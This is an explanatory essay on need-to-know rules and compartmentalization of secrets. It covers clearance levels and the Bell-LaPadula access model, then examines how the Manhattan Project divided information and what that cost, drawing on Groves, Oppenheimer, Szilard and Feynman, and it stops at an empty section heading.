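# Compartmentalization and Need-to-Know: What Dividing Secret Work Protects and What It Costs

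## How need-to-know rules work

Compartmentalization means dividing secret information into parts so that each person sees only some of them. US agencies also write "compartmentation". It goes together with the need-to-know rule, under which people get secret information only if their task requires it, however trusted they are. Armies, intelligence services, weapons laboratories and some companies work this way. Many later American programs were modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

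Every need-to-know rule trades one kind of loss against another. The Congressional Research Service (2011), which does research for the US Congress, described this tradeoff as part of an intelligence officer's daily work. Sharing a secret too widely may lose the officer the source it came from, while sharing it too narrowly may keep it from people who need it. Most disputes about compartmentalization are about how an organization should balance these two risks.

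### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A clearance is an official judgment that a person is trustworthy enough to hold secrets up to a stated level. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three American levels by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Landwehr explained in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (1981) that an agency investigates a person's background before granting a clearance, and does so more thoroughly for higher levels.

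Under the 2009 order, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information in question before seeing it. *Access to Classified Information* (1995), an earlier presidential order, distinguishes "need for access" from "need-to-know." "Need for access" means that an employee's work requires information at a certain level, such as Secret. "Need-to-know" means that the work requires the specific information. For example, an accountant who audits secret missile contracts needs access to the Secret level but does not need to know how the missiles steer.

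Need-to-know rules apply regardless of seniority. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service policy *Access to Classified Documents*, for example, nobody has a right to classified information solely because of grade or position.

People who have passed the first test face a second because, Landwehr argued, a secret is easier to control when fewer people know it, and few people need everything at a given level. Officials therefore group some subjects into compartments. A compartment is a named body of secret information with its own list of people admitted to it. In Landwehr's example, a document in the NUCLEAR compartment, which holds information about nuclear weapons, might be marked "SECRET, NUCLEAR". A document can belong to several compartments, and a reader must be on the list for all of them. The names are often codewords. The best-documented one, according to the textbook *Security Engineering*,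 is Ultra, which covered British and American decrypts of German messages in the Second World War.

In effect, a compartment is a need-to-know judgment that officials make in advance for a whole subject and write down as a list. But as Landwehr noted, someone who passes a document to a colleague with all the right clearances must still judge whether that colleague needs it.

The order allows a stricter arrangement, the special access program, which only a few of the most senior officials may create. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review each program every year.

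### The formal access rule

Computers forced people to state these rules exactly. A paper document is kept in a safe or held by someone who can ask why a visitor wants it. Landwehr warned that on a shared computer without strict need-to-know controls, a user could secretly look through every file at or below their clearance level.

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, wrote down the rule that a machine should enforce. They worked at MITRE, a research organization, in a program that the US Air Force sponsored. Their model gives each user's programs a clearance level and a set of "needs-to-know categories", which correspond to compartments, and gives each file a level and a set of its own. In plain notation, a person *p* may read a document *d* only if

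level(*p*) ≥ level(*d*) and compartments(*p*) ⊇ compartments(*d*)

where ⊇ means "contains all of". If anyone has access to a document while either half of the rule fails, the system is in what Bell and LaPadula called a compromise state.

Suppose a government is building a secret aircraft. Each paper on the project is marked Secret or the higher level, Top Secret, and belongs to one or both of two compartments, ENGINE and RADAR. Hale, a senior official, has a Top Secret clearance but belongs only to ENGINE. Moreno, a technician who fits the radar next to the engine, has a Secret clearance and belongs to both compartments. Singh, who makes the parts work together, has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to both.

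| Document | Hale: Top Secret, ENGINE | Moreno: Secret, ENGINE and RADAR | Singh: Top Secret, ENGINE and RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, ENGINE | may read | may read | may read |
| Top Secret, ENGINE | may read | refused: level too low | may read |
| Secret, RADAR | refused: not in RADAR | may read | may read |
| Secret, ENGINE and RADAR | refused: not in RADAR | may read | may read |

Hale has a higher clearance than Moreno but cannot open the radar papers that Moreno reads every day. Hale's membership of ENGINE is not enough to open the last document either, because the rule requires membership of every compartment on the label. Moreno cannot read the Top Secret engine papers that Hale can, so neither person's access includes all of the other's. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order, and it lets an organization stop information from moving sideways between units as well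 as downward from high levels to low ones.

Singh is a coordinator, a person allowed to see across compartments and combine their contents. The table shows only what the formal rule permits, even for Singh. If Singh asked for an engine paper unrelated to the current task, its holder should refuse.

Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure over time if a machine applies the rule without exception. If the system starts with no improper access, grants new access only when both halves of the rule hold, and keeps all levels and compartments fixed, then old access remains proper and new access is proper, so every later state is secure. The result also holds if people only gain clearance and compartments and documents only lose them, since each such change makes the rule easier to satisfy. Changes in the other direction are harder to handle, because someone may lose a clearance while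 the file is open on their screen. Bell and LaPadula expected such changes to raise severe questions about whether the system would remain workable.

"Secure" here means only that information does not leak, not that people can get the information they need to do their jobs. The two men acknowledged that a designer could choose rules under which users never obtain any information, and the proof would still hold.

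Later versions of the model also restricted writing. A program working with Secret files may not write to an unclassified one, because it could copy a secret to a place where an uncleared person would find it. Landwehr thought the model's main problem was that it forbade many operations that were in fact safe. Designers had to either accept a system that did less or exempt some programs from the rule and trust them.

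### Four things an organization can withhold

The formal rule governs documents, so it mostly covers technical content such as drawings, measurements, formulas, and the names of sources. An organization can also withhold the purpose of a task, the activities of other units, or the existence of the whole project. Each kind of withheld information affects the work differently, and the outcomes of the historical cases depended on which kind a worker lacked.

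If the organization withholds technical content, a machinist in the aircraft program may know that a part is a turbine blade for a new engine but not have the data on its alloy. Some jobs are impossible without this kind of data, but others don't require it, since a person can shape metal to a drawing without knowing the chemistry.

Purpose is what a task is for, as distinct from the instructions for doing it. A machinist may have a complete drawing of a blade and no idea that it will go into an engine. The drawing is enough as long as it is correct. But a machinist who does not know that the blade will spin at great speed in hot gas has little chance of noticing a wrong dimension or judging which scratches matter. Explaining the purpose can be easy, since "this is for an engine" contains no formula, but the risk to security depends on the project. If the main secret is that anyone is attempting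 the project at all, that one sentence may be more useful to a spy than a drawer of drawings.

A machinist who knows both the technical content and the purpose of the work may still know nothing about other units, including whether another workshop is making the same blade or has already found that the alloy cracks.

Hiding a project's existence affects people outside it most, because they cannot offer help, ask for results or object to a plan they do not know about. It also takes more effort than hiding the project's content. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh illustrate the difference with a database of ship cargoes that contains a secret entry for missiles bound for Iran. One method, which the slides describe as American, shows users with low clearances a cover story of spares bound for Cyprus. This hides the existence of a secret, but users may act on the false record. The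 other method, which the slides describe as British, replaces the cargo and destination with the word "classified", which is honest but reveals that there is something to find out.

### Who decides, and what they must predict

For everyday requests, whoever holds the information decides whether to share it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service expressly places the final responsibility on the person who possesses or controls the information, not on the person who wants it. In a leaflet, NCIS (2013), the US Navy's investigative service, reminded holders that they need the courage to question a colleague before answering and that they should report someone who keeps asking without an obvious reason. Other people can limit the holder's choice. Whoever controls a compartment's access list decides who may be considered, and the agency that produced a document can mark it to forbid passing it to another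 agency without permission.

All need-to-know rules rest on an assumption identified by the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, that someone can know in advance who will have a use for the information. This is reasonable for routine work, where a supervisor can say with some confidence which drawings a machinist will want this week. It is much weaker in research and intelligence analysis, where a fact often becomes important only when somebody combines it with another fact. The person holding a document doesn't know what problem someone else is working on, and that other person hasn't seen the document and may not know that it exists.

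A holder who is unsure also has reasons to say no. The Commission observed that officials who share too much risk criminal, civil and administrative penalties, while nobody punishes them for failing to share. Executive Order 13526 does require agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access, and it lets agencies inform people without clearances in an emergency that threatens lives. But need-to-know is one of those conditions, so outside emergencies the duty to share covers only people whom someone has already judged to need the information.

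### What the rule protects and what it may cost

The rule guards first against insiders, people with authorized access who leak or spy. Background checks miss some of these people, so need-to-know limits what any one of them can take. In the aircraft program, a spy in Hale's position could hand over the engine secrets but not the radar secrets. The rule cannot protect ENGINE from Hale, who meets every condition for reading it, and it protects least against a disloyal coordinator.

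Need-to-know also guards against careless talk and capture, since people cannot reveal what they don't know, whether by accident or under interrogation. The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know a secret, and researchers have tried to calculate the rate.

Dividing information can protect a secret even when the separate parts look harmless, because an enemy who obtains one part may learn very little. Landwehr imagined a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a caption giving the location of a secret beam weapon. Each could be unclassified on its own, but the two together might be Top Secret. The 2009 order likewise lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the individual items do not.

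Dividing information also hinders the organization's own staff. If the meaning lies in the combination, employees who each hold one part may miss it just as a spy would, and a warning can go unrecognized even though the organization has every piece of it. People who do not know the purpose of their work may repeat errors they would otherwise notice. Units that do not know of each other may solve the same problem twice. A coordinator can fix some of this, but only by seeing enough to become a serious risk, and only for connections the coordinator has the time and knowledge to notice.

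Need-to-know rules also weaken oversight, because they keep out inspectors too. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Yet for a special access program, it allows an agency head to limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to the office's director and one other member, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. The order also encourages people to challenge secrecy they think improper and protects them from retribution when they do, but this applies to authorized holders, who are already allowed to see the information.

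## How the Manhattan Project divided its secrets, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project, which the United States ran with British and Canadian partners, grew out of a small research effort that a government committee had overseen since 1939. The Army took over in 1942. According to the American Institute of Physics, it put Colonel Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers in charge on September 17. Groves became a general within the week and ran the project until a civilian agency replaced him at the end of 1946.

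The work took place at widely separated sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, from the common form. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, a second possible explosive. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on the reactors and plutonium chemistry, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

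### Sites, badges and permissions

Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Employees passed an FBI background check, signed a pledge of silence and wore a badge that showed their job and clearance level. Managers told them only what they needed to know, and they could discuss their work only with designated supervisors. Groves also set up his own intelligence and surveillance organizations, which reported directly to him instead of through normal military channels.

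The rules for contact between Los Alamos and Chicago, which date from June 1943, were fairly typical. Named representatives of the two laboratories could write to each other, and those from Los Alamos could visit Chicago. Anyone else who wanted to discuss something in Chicago needed special permission from Groves's office. The representatives could discuss chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties of the materials. They could not discuss how to design or run the production reactors or how to design the bomb, and they could not compare when Los Alamos would need large amounts of material with when the plants could supply it. Only three people at Los Alamos were to receive estimates of the supply dates.

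The project hid even the existence of Los Alamos from most outsiders. This made it awkward for the laboratory's engineers to get the data they needed on guns, armor plate and explosives from other military research agencies, so they used blind addresses, a Denver telephone number and identity cards from a different government body. A purchasing office in Los Angeles ordered the laboratory's supplies, because anyone who saw the orders might have guessed what the laboratory was making and how far it had got. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves recalled that he generally visited universities in civilian clothes, because people on a campus would wonder what a general was doing there.

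High rank did not bring access here either. The Army officers who ran the town around the Los Alamos laboratory mostly did not know what the scientists were working on. The University of California held the contract to operate the laboratory, but the university's officers could not join discussions of technical policy. In a part of the same interview also published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves said that President Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins knew the project was building plants but knew none of the details.

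The museum's account of the badges and the Department of Energy's history of the rules at Los Alamos, *Scientists and Security*, give a rough picture of what people at four levels knew.

| Person | Technical content | Purpose of the project | Other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator, Oak Ridge | Instructions for the job | Usually did not know | Usually knew nothing |
| Engineer, Oak Ridge | What the job required | Junior engineers usually did not know; the most senior usually knew it was a bomb | Little without special permission |
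| Group leader, Los Alamos | Most of the laboratory's scientific work | Knew | Some research results, but not plant engineering or production schedules |
| Groves | Whatever he asked for | Knew | Knew, and controlled contact between them |

The ranks differed most in what they knew about the purpose of their work, and the physicist Richard Feynman saw the effects at both Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

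The museum probably overstates slightly when it calls Groves the only person who knew about the entire project. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) described a Military Policy Committee above Groves. Its chairman was Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, a chemist who advised Groves on science, attended every meeting. These men followed the main decisions at all the sites, though Groves was the only one of them who ran the project day to day.

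### Why Groves kept people apart

In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves stated his rule that each person should know everything needed to do the job and nothing else. This rule also required managers to tell workers whatever their jobs required, and some of the scientists' strongest complaints were that Groves's own restrictions withheld information they needed for their work.

One of Groves's reasons, according to the museum, was his fear that an enemy spy network might piece together stray phrases, names and bits of knowledge to reconstruct the project. He applied the same reasoning to newspapers. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), a blog post, reprints the part of the memoir in which he explained that the press should publish nothing that revealed vital information or drew attention to any phase of the work.

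When Groves handed the project over to David Lilienthal, the head of the new civilian agency, he said he had employed people whose loyalty he was unsure of. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he probably meant the physicist Leo Szilard, among others. Need-to-know let Groves use such people's skills while limiting what they could betray.

His other main reason was efficiency. He argued in the memoir that compartmentalization made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that they were there to make a weapon rather than to satisfy their curiosity. He used the same phrase about designs in an interview that Voices of the Manhattan Project published, where he said that scientists and engineers had to stop searching for perfection because someone would always think of another improvement just as they got close to it. On his first visit to Chicago he found four or five competing proposals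 for cooling the reactor and cut them to two before lunch, with helium as the favorite. The project later went back to water, one of the options he had passed over, after engineers from the chemical company DuPont found problems with helium.

So the story supports Groves on the value of quick decisions, but it does not show that keeping people ignorant led to good ones. The detonators that set off the explosives in the plutonium bomb are a better example for his case. The early ones were unreliable, and Groves gave the job of improving them to DuPont's ordinary explosives department. He recalled that the job itself was not secret and that the department simply learned, in confidence, what was wanted. By his account, the new detonators arrived less than 30 days before the bomb's use and reduced the risk of a failure caused by detonators from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000. People who make detonators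 can test them without knowing much about the bomb, so a good specification was enough.

Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, traced Groves's attitude to his view of the project as a whole. Goldberg observed that popular histories had emphasized the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos. Groves saw their contribution as crucial, but as only one of many critical components. The project also needed factories, suppliers and construction crews, and to a manager who thought this way, a physicist was no more entitled to know about the whole project than a plant engineer was.

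The two reasons lead to different rules. If spying is the only danger, managers can relax the restrictions once they have people they trust on a secure enough site. If distraction is also a danger, they should limit what even completely loyal people are told. Groves had to choose between these rules when the physicists at Los Alamos asked to talk freely among themselves.

### Free discussion inside the fence

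J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, argued that the laboratory could not do its job without open internal communication. It was working under a deadline in a barely explored field, and nobody could foresee many of the problems. A new nuclear measurement, for instance, could determine what the chemists and weapon designers had to do next, so a supervisor could not decide in advance who would need which result.

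Oppenheimer also argued that he could not hire the people he wanted under the Army's normal rules. In a letter of February 1, 1943, printed in his *Letters and Recollections* (1980), he told Conant which conditions Isidor Rabi and three other physicists considered indispensable. They wanted a civilian laboratory that would decide its own security measures, although the military could carry them out. Oppenheimer was willing to become an Army officer, but he agreed with them about security. He warned that refusing the conditions would cause a real delay, because some physicists would stay away and others would arrive with misgivings that made them less useful.

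Groves and Conant replied on February 25 with terms that met the security condition. Oppenheimer would be responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, and the Army's commanding officer would supply guards to enforce whatever precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary. They met the other condition only for the experimental stage, during which the laboratory would be civilian. Once large-scale trials began, no earlier than January 1, 1944, its scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers. The physicist Robert Bacher accepted a job on the understanding that his letter of acceptance was also his resignation, effective on the day the Army took over. Groves never carried out the plan, and Bacher stayed through the war.

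In return for freedom inside the laboratory, the scientists accepted stricter controls around it. The laboratory stood on an isolated mesa. The Department of Energy describes a 9½-foot fence around the technical area, with barbed wire, alarms and floodlights, and a second fence around the whole town. Censors began reading personal mail in December 1943. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. The Army later allowed short trips, but security men watched the nearby towns.

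Before the laboratory could use its new freedom, it had to undo the effects of the earlier secrecy. Oppenheimer wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in March 1943 that information had been so highly compartmentalized that the new staff would gain from a long and thorough discussion. The laboratory held a conference in April, which opened with lectures by Robert Serber on the basic theory of the bomb because most participants had seen only part of the project.

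By June, Oppenheimer had settled the internal rules. Anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or make it easier for them to keep secrets. This test was more generous than need-to-know, since a document can help someone whose task does not strictly require it. Group leaders could release specific information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with the right clearance. Nobody regulated conversation, though the laboratory urged people to think before they spoke.

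The most disputed part of the arrangement was the colloquium, a weekly meeting on the laboratory's technical work. A scientist who went regularly would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, but not technicians or other employees. Groves also forbade discussion of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and of production schedules. Speakers could leave out exact quantities when these had more military than scientific value.

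Groves's objection to the colloquium had some merit. The laboratory already had seminars, reports and group leaders' meetings for sharing technical news, and the colloquium strengthened people's sense of shared responsibility more than it helped with any particular calculation. It also gave any disloyal scientist access to a great deal of secret information, and at least two scientists at Los Alamos were spying for the Soviet Union.

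It is hard to say how much the openness at Los Alamos helped, since there was no comparable laboratory under the normal rules, but some cases suggest that it did. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr began visiting in December 1943, he found that day-to-day production problems had drawn the physicists away from basic questions. They had neglected the fission process itself, so they could not reliably predict some important effects. Bohr's interest led to new experiments that settled many of these questions. He might well have missed the gap if he had been free to talk to only one group.

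### Condon's resignation

This freedom did not extend outside the laboratory, and the first prominent scientist to resign over the restrictions was Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist who had come to help Oppenheimer run the laboratory. Condon left in 1943, within six weeks of joining the project. According to the encyclopedia article *Edward Condon*, the quarrel began when Groves objected to Oppenheimer discussing the work with Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves. He wrote in his resignation letter that the security measures worried him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective, and that he would be more use to the war effort at Westinghouse.

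Oppenheimer and Compton each directed a major laboratory in the same project, so the dispute was about their need to know and had little to do with their trustworthiness. Still, Condon's letter described what the rules would do to him, so it is evidence about morale rather than about the progress of the bomb. The laboratory certainly lost one experienced administrator at a time when it had very few. Groves approved the limited exchanges with Chicago in June, the month after Condon left.

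### Szilard's eighteen months

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Time reported in 1945 that Oppenheimer accepted some enforced secrecy as obviously necessary but also defended "the gossip of scientists who get together". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard went much further. According to the Department of Energy, he had helped Albert Einstein write the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt about a German bomb. He later worked with Fermi in New York and Chicago on the first nuclear chain reaction.

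Szilard testified to a Senate committee on December 10, 1945. According to Leviero's New York Times report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard's main claim was that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months because scientists could not connect related facts. The Associated Press reported that when a senator asked about the delay, Szilard's best guess was that the bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944. The first test took place in July 1945.

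His chief example was uranium-235, which he called light uranium. He said compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realizing that they might produce enough of it to make bombs. British scientists, of whom he named Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Francis Simon, were not divided in this way. They reached that conclusion and passed it to the US government in mid-1941. He argued that if the Americans had reached it in the fall of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

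Groves did not take over until September 1942, so his system could not have kept the Americans from the right conclusion in 1940 and 1941. The example could still count against compartmentalization in general, depending on what the scientists would have had to share.

To see that a uranium bomb was practical, someone had to combine evidence that uranium-235 was the right material, an estimate of how much a bomb would need, and a judgment about whether a factory could separate that much. American scientists had the evidence about uranium-235 early. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project* that by March 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia University and Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 was the form that splits when slow neutrons hit it. But a bomb needs a chain reaction with fast neutrons, since with slow ones the metal might blow itself apart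 before much of it had reacted. The necessary experiments required enriched samples, which nobody had. Better communication alone would not have filled this gap, because no American yet had the missing knowledge.

The Americans were also well aware of the question about factories. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, released in August 1945, Smyth lists Szilard among those at the April 1940 meeting of the government's uranium committee. Smyth recorded that one of the three questions guiding the research program of June 1940 was whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale. Fermi and Szilard were then directly in charge of the chain-reaction work at Columbia, where Dunning also worked. They were concentrating on a slow-neutron reaction in ordinary uranium, which looked the easiest to produce.

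Szilard's explanation requires that some American had a result that would have completed the argument, and that a secrecy rule kept it from the person who needed it. The newspaper reports of his testimony do not identify such a case, though one may have existed. It is also possible that the Americans were slow because they were thinking mainly about slow neutrons and had very little money. The first transfer of government funds, in early 1940, was $6,000.

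The length of the delay is also doubtful. From the fall of 1940 to the middle of 1941 is about nine months, while the invasion of Europe came fourteen months before the United States used the bomb. A nine-month head start would have had to save at least fourteen months. That could have happened if earlier confidence had also brought earlier money and construction, but important quantities were still unknown long afterward. Groves recalled that on his first visit to Chicago the scientists could estimate the material needed for a bomb only to within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

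Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, told an Army captain at the hearing to get a transcript to Groves, who might wish to rebut the testimony. In his interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves explained the slow start differently. Asked who had made the major decisions before he arrived, he answered "nobody". He said that a committee had been in charge, that its membership and structure kept changing, and that academics were used to putting decisions off. He also called Szilard a menace to the project's success. Neither man was neutral, since Groves was defending his own methods and Szilard had opposed Army control from the beginning. But Groves's explanation fits the known events before 1942 at least as well as Szilard's.

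Goldberg's view of the project also weakens Szilard's argument about the later years. If the scientists' work was only one of many critical components, faster progress in physics would have brought the bomb forward only if the plants had also delivered their material sooner. Szilard did give one example about production, charging that security rules had stopped American scientists from discussing how to make plutonium with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process on their own. The Americans may have lost something by not hearing of it sooner, but it is an odd example of the harm of isolation because the isolated group found the better method.

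The schedules Groves kept out of the colloquium are stronger evidence against his rules. The bomb designers needed to know when uranium-235 and plutonium would arrive, and in what form. In the summer of 1943, the estimates that reached Los Alamos were vague, incomplete and contradictory. The laboratory's governing board, made up of Oppenheimer and his senior colleagues, concluded that it could not make a schedule and that unnecessary delays were certain. It urged that Los Alamos keep a full-time representative at Oak Ridge. In November, Oppenheimer finally got permission to visit the plants there.

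This was a failure by Groves's own standard, because the designers could not do their jobs properly without the dates. How much it delayed the work is less clear, because the board predicted delays but did not measure them, and the designers could not have finished a bomb before the material arrived anyway. The problem eased in the spring of 1944, when shipments began to reach Los Alamos and the scientists could see for themselves what the plants were producing.

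## What happened when Manhattan Project workers were told more

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman described two occasions when the Army told workers more than it had planned. At Oak Ridge, engineers who handled uranium learned enough physics to avoid an accidental chain reaction. At Los Alamos, soldiers who ran calculating machines learned what they were calculating, and their output rose sharply. The Oak Ridge story is about safety and includes no productivity figures, though people often place the rise in output there.

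Feynman published these memories in 1976, some thirty years after the war, and he enjoyed telling a good story. Other records support parts of both accounts but suggest that his best-known number is too high.

### Uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

When Oak Ridge was making its first tiny amounts of enriched uranium, the staff had to measure how much of each sample was uranium-235. Los Alamos sent instructions, but the staff never got the measurement right. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but gave way when Segrè insisted.

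At the plant, Segrè saw people wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it would explode. Nobody there had considered this. According to Feynman, even the senior staff did not know how the bomb worked. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2005)* is consistent with this account. Wilcox, a chemist who joined the project in 1943, worked with uranium that people called only by a code name, "Tuballoy".

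A chain reaction happens when neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can keep this going. Neutrons leave a nucleus at high speed, but in water they slow down as they collide with hydrogen atoms. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a chain reaction can start with far less uranium in a tank of solution than in a lump of metal.

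The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman recalled as about 20 kilograms, and concluded that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But the officers who decided that Oak Ridge did not need any nuclear physics did not know about the effect of water, and knowing it would have changed their minds.

Feynman said that water cuts the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction to a hundredth. Later accidents allow a rough check. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, a list of accidental chain reactions at American nuclear sites, includes one at Los Alamos in 1949 with about 1 kilogram of uranium-235 in 13.6 liters of water. A 1954 accident at the same laboratory involved a bare metal sphere of 53 kilograms, about fifty times as much. Part of the difference came from graphite around the 1949 solution, which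 reflected escaping neutrons back into it. Feynman probably exaggerated the ratio, but a plant that relied on a limit of 20 kilograms was far less safe than its staff believed.

Feynman also said the plant would have blown up, which is misleading. The 30 to 40 million billion fissions in the 1949 accident released enough heat to warm that much water by about 20 degrees Celsius. The greater danger is the burst of radiation, which can kill people nearby, as Feynman said elsewhere in his account. Scientists at Los Alamos knew about chain reactions in solution from experience. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Water Boiler Reactor*, the chemist Gerhart Friedlander recalled putting the first batch of enriched uranium from Oak Ridge into a small reactor that ran on dissolved fuel.

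Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together, Robert Christy's for uranium in solution and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the ones just behind the wall in the next room. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks might behave like a single mass of uranium.

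The remedies were fairly simple. The staff could add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and space the boxes according to certain rules. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to pass on only these instructions. Feynman replied that people could not obey the rules unless they understood how it all worked. He added a warning Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies: Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff had that understanding. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

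After Feynman's explanation, the engineers set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. A few months later they showed him drawings of a new building for the separated uranium. They had tried to design it so that no single stuck valve could let too much uranium build up. Feynman could not read the drawings. He pointed to a symbol, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and realized he had found a flaw.

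Feynman told this as a story about luck, but it also suggests why an explanation helped more than rules would have. The engineers understood the plant, which Feynman did not, and once he had explained the physics they could work out what a stuck valve would do. Rules from Los Alamos would have covered only the dangers that someone there had thought of, and even Segrè had missed the boxes behind the wall.

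Nobody tried giving Oak Ridge the rules alone, so they might have been enough. The details of the visit also depend on Feynman's memory. *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a history by the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, mentions two other facilities there for experiments on chain reactions before 1950. The site did develop its own expertise, but this does not confirm what Feynman said to the colonel. Still, the danger was real, and the Army gave up little secrecy to reduce it, because the engineers needed to know how neutrons behave in water, not how to design a bomb.

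### Punched-card operators at Los Alamos

The soldiers at Los Alamos were working on the plutonium bomb, which used implosion. Explosives around a ball of plutonium squeezed it until a chain reaction could run through it. Plutonium was too scarce for the laboratory to test one design after another, so its theoretical division had to calculate what each would do. The calculations were too much work for people with desk calculators, so the laboratory ordered accounting machines from IBM. They arrived on April 4, 1944, according to Archer's *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (2021).

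Businesses used these machines for bookkeeping. Each did a particular job, such as adding, multiplying or sorting, with numbers punched into cards. Harlow and Metropolis explained in *Computing & Computers* how the laboratory adapted them. One card held the numbers for one point in the bomb, and a deck of cards described the whole implosion at one instant. The operators carried the deck through about a dozen machines to advance the calculation by one small step in time. Then they started again with the new numbers.

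Most of the operators belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit of recruits with technical skills. Feynman remembered them as clever boys from high school, but Archer found that the unit recruited at colleges and universities and had the Army's highest average score on its general classification test. None of the operators had used punched-card machines before. They punched and moved cards full of numbers without knowing what the numbers meant.

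When Feynman took over the group, he decided that this was the real trouble. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave a lecture about the project. The soldiers learned that they were helping to fight the war and how to read their results. A higher pressure, for example, meant the bomb would release more energy. Feynman described the effect as a "complete transformation". He said the soldiers worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used.

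### How much faster the work became

Feynman's figures are famous, but the two historians who have studied the computing group most closely give different ones.

| Account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in nine months | 9 problems in three months |
| Archer | Fewer than one a month, and none in March 1945 | 12 problems from April to July 1945 |
| Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers* | About three months for each problem | About three weeks for each problem |

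Feynman and Archer counted how many problems the group finished in a given period, while Lewis gave the time that each one took. If a group works on one problem at a time, it is easy to convert one figure into the other. When several problems run at once, the conversion is

time per problem = problems in progress ÷ problems finished per month

Suppose the operators always have three problems in progress and finish three a month. Each problem then takes a month, although a result comes out about every ten days. Compared with a group that works on one problem at a time and takes three months on each, they finish nine times as many problems but solve each one only three times as fast.

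Feynman had to explain this to Christy shortly before the first bomb test in July 1945. Christy wanted the results for the final design within about a month. He pointed out that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month and concluded that each took two or three weeks. Feynman answered that a problem took much longer, because the group was working on several at once. Lewis's figure of three weeks may also come from converting a monthly rate into a time per problem. The rate in this conversation is lower than the three problems a month that Feynman reported elsewhere in the same account.

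The accounts differ most about the period before the lecture. Lewis counted eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944. The machines had arrived in April, so the group finished those eight in almost exactly nine months, the same period in which Feynman remembered it finishing three. Feynman may have misremembered or left out some smaller problems. The accounts also differ on the first problem, which took three months according to Lewis but less than two by Archer's dates.

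The historians' counts imply a smaller improvement than Feynman's ninefold figure, though still a large one. The group's output probably rose to between three and four and a half times its earlier rate. If the group finished no problems between January and March 1945, it averaged two-thirds of a problem a month in its first year, and the later rate of three a month was four and a half times that. Any problem finished between January and March would raise the earlier average and make the increase smaller. Archer put the earlier rate below one a month, which would make the increase more than threefold.

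### Colored decks and small repairs

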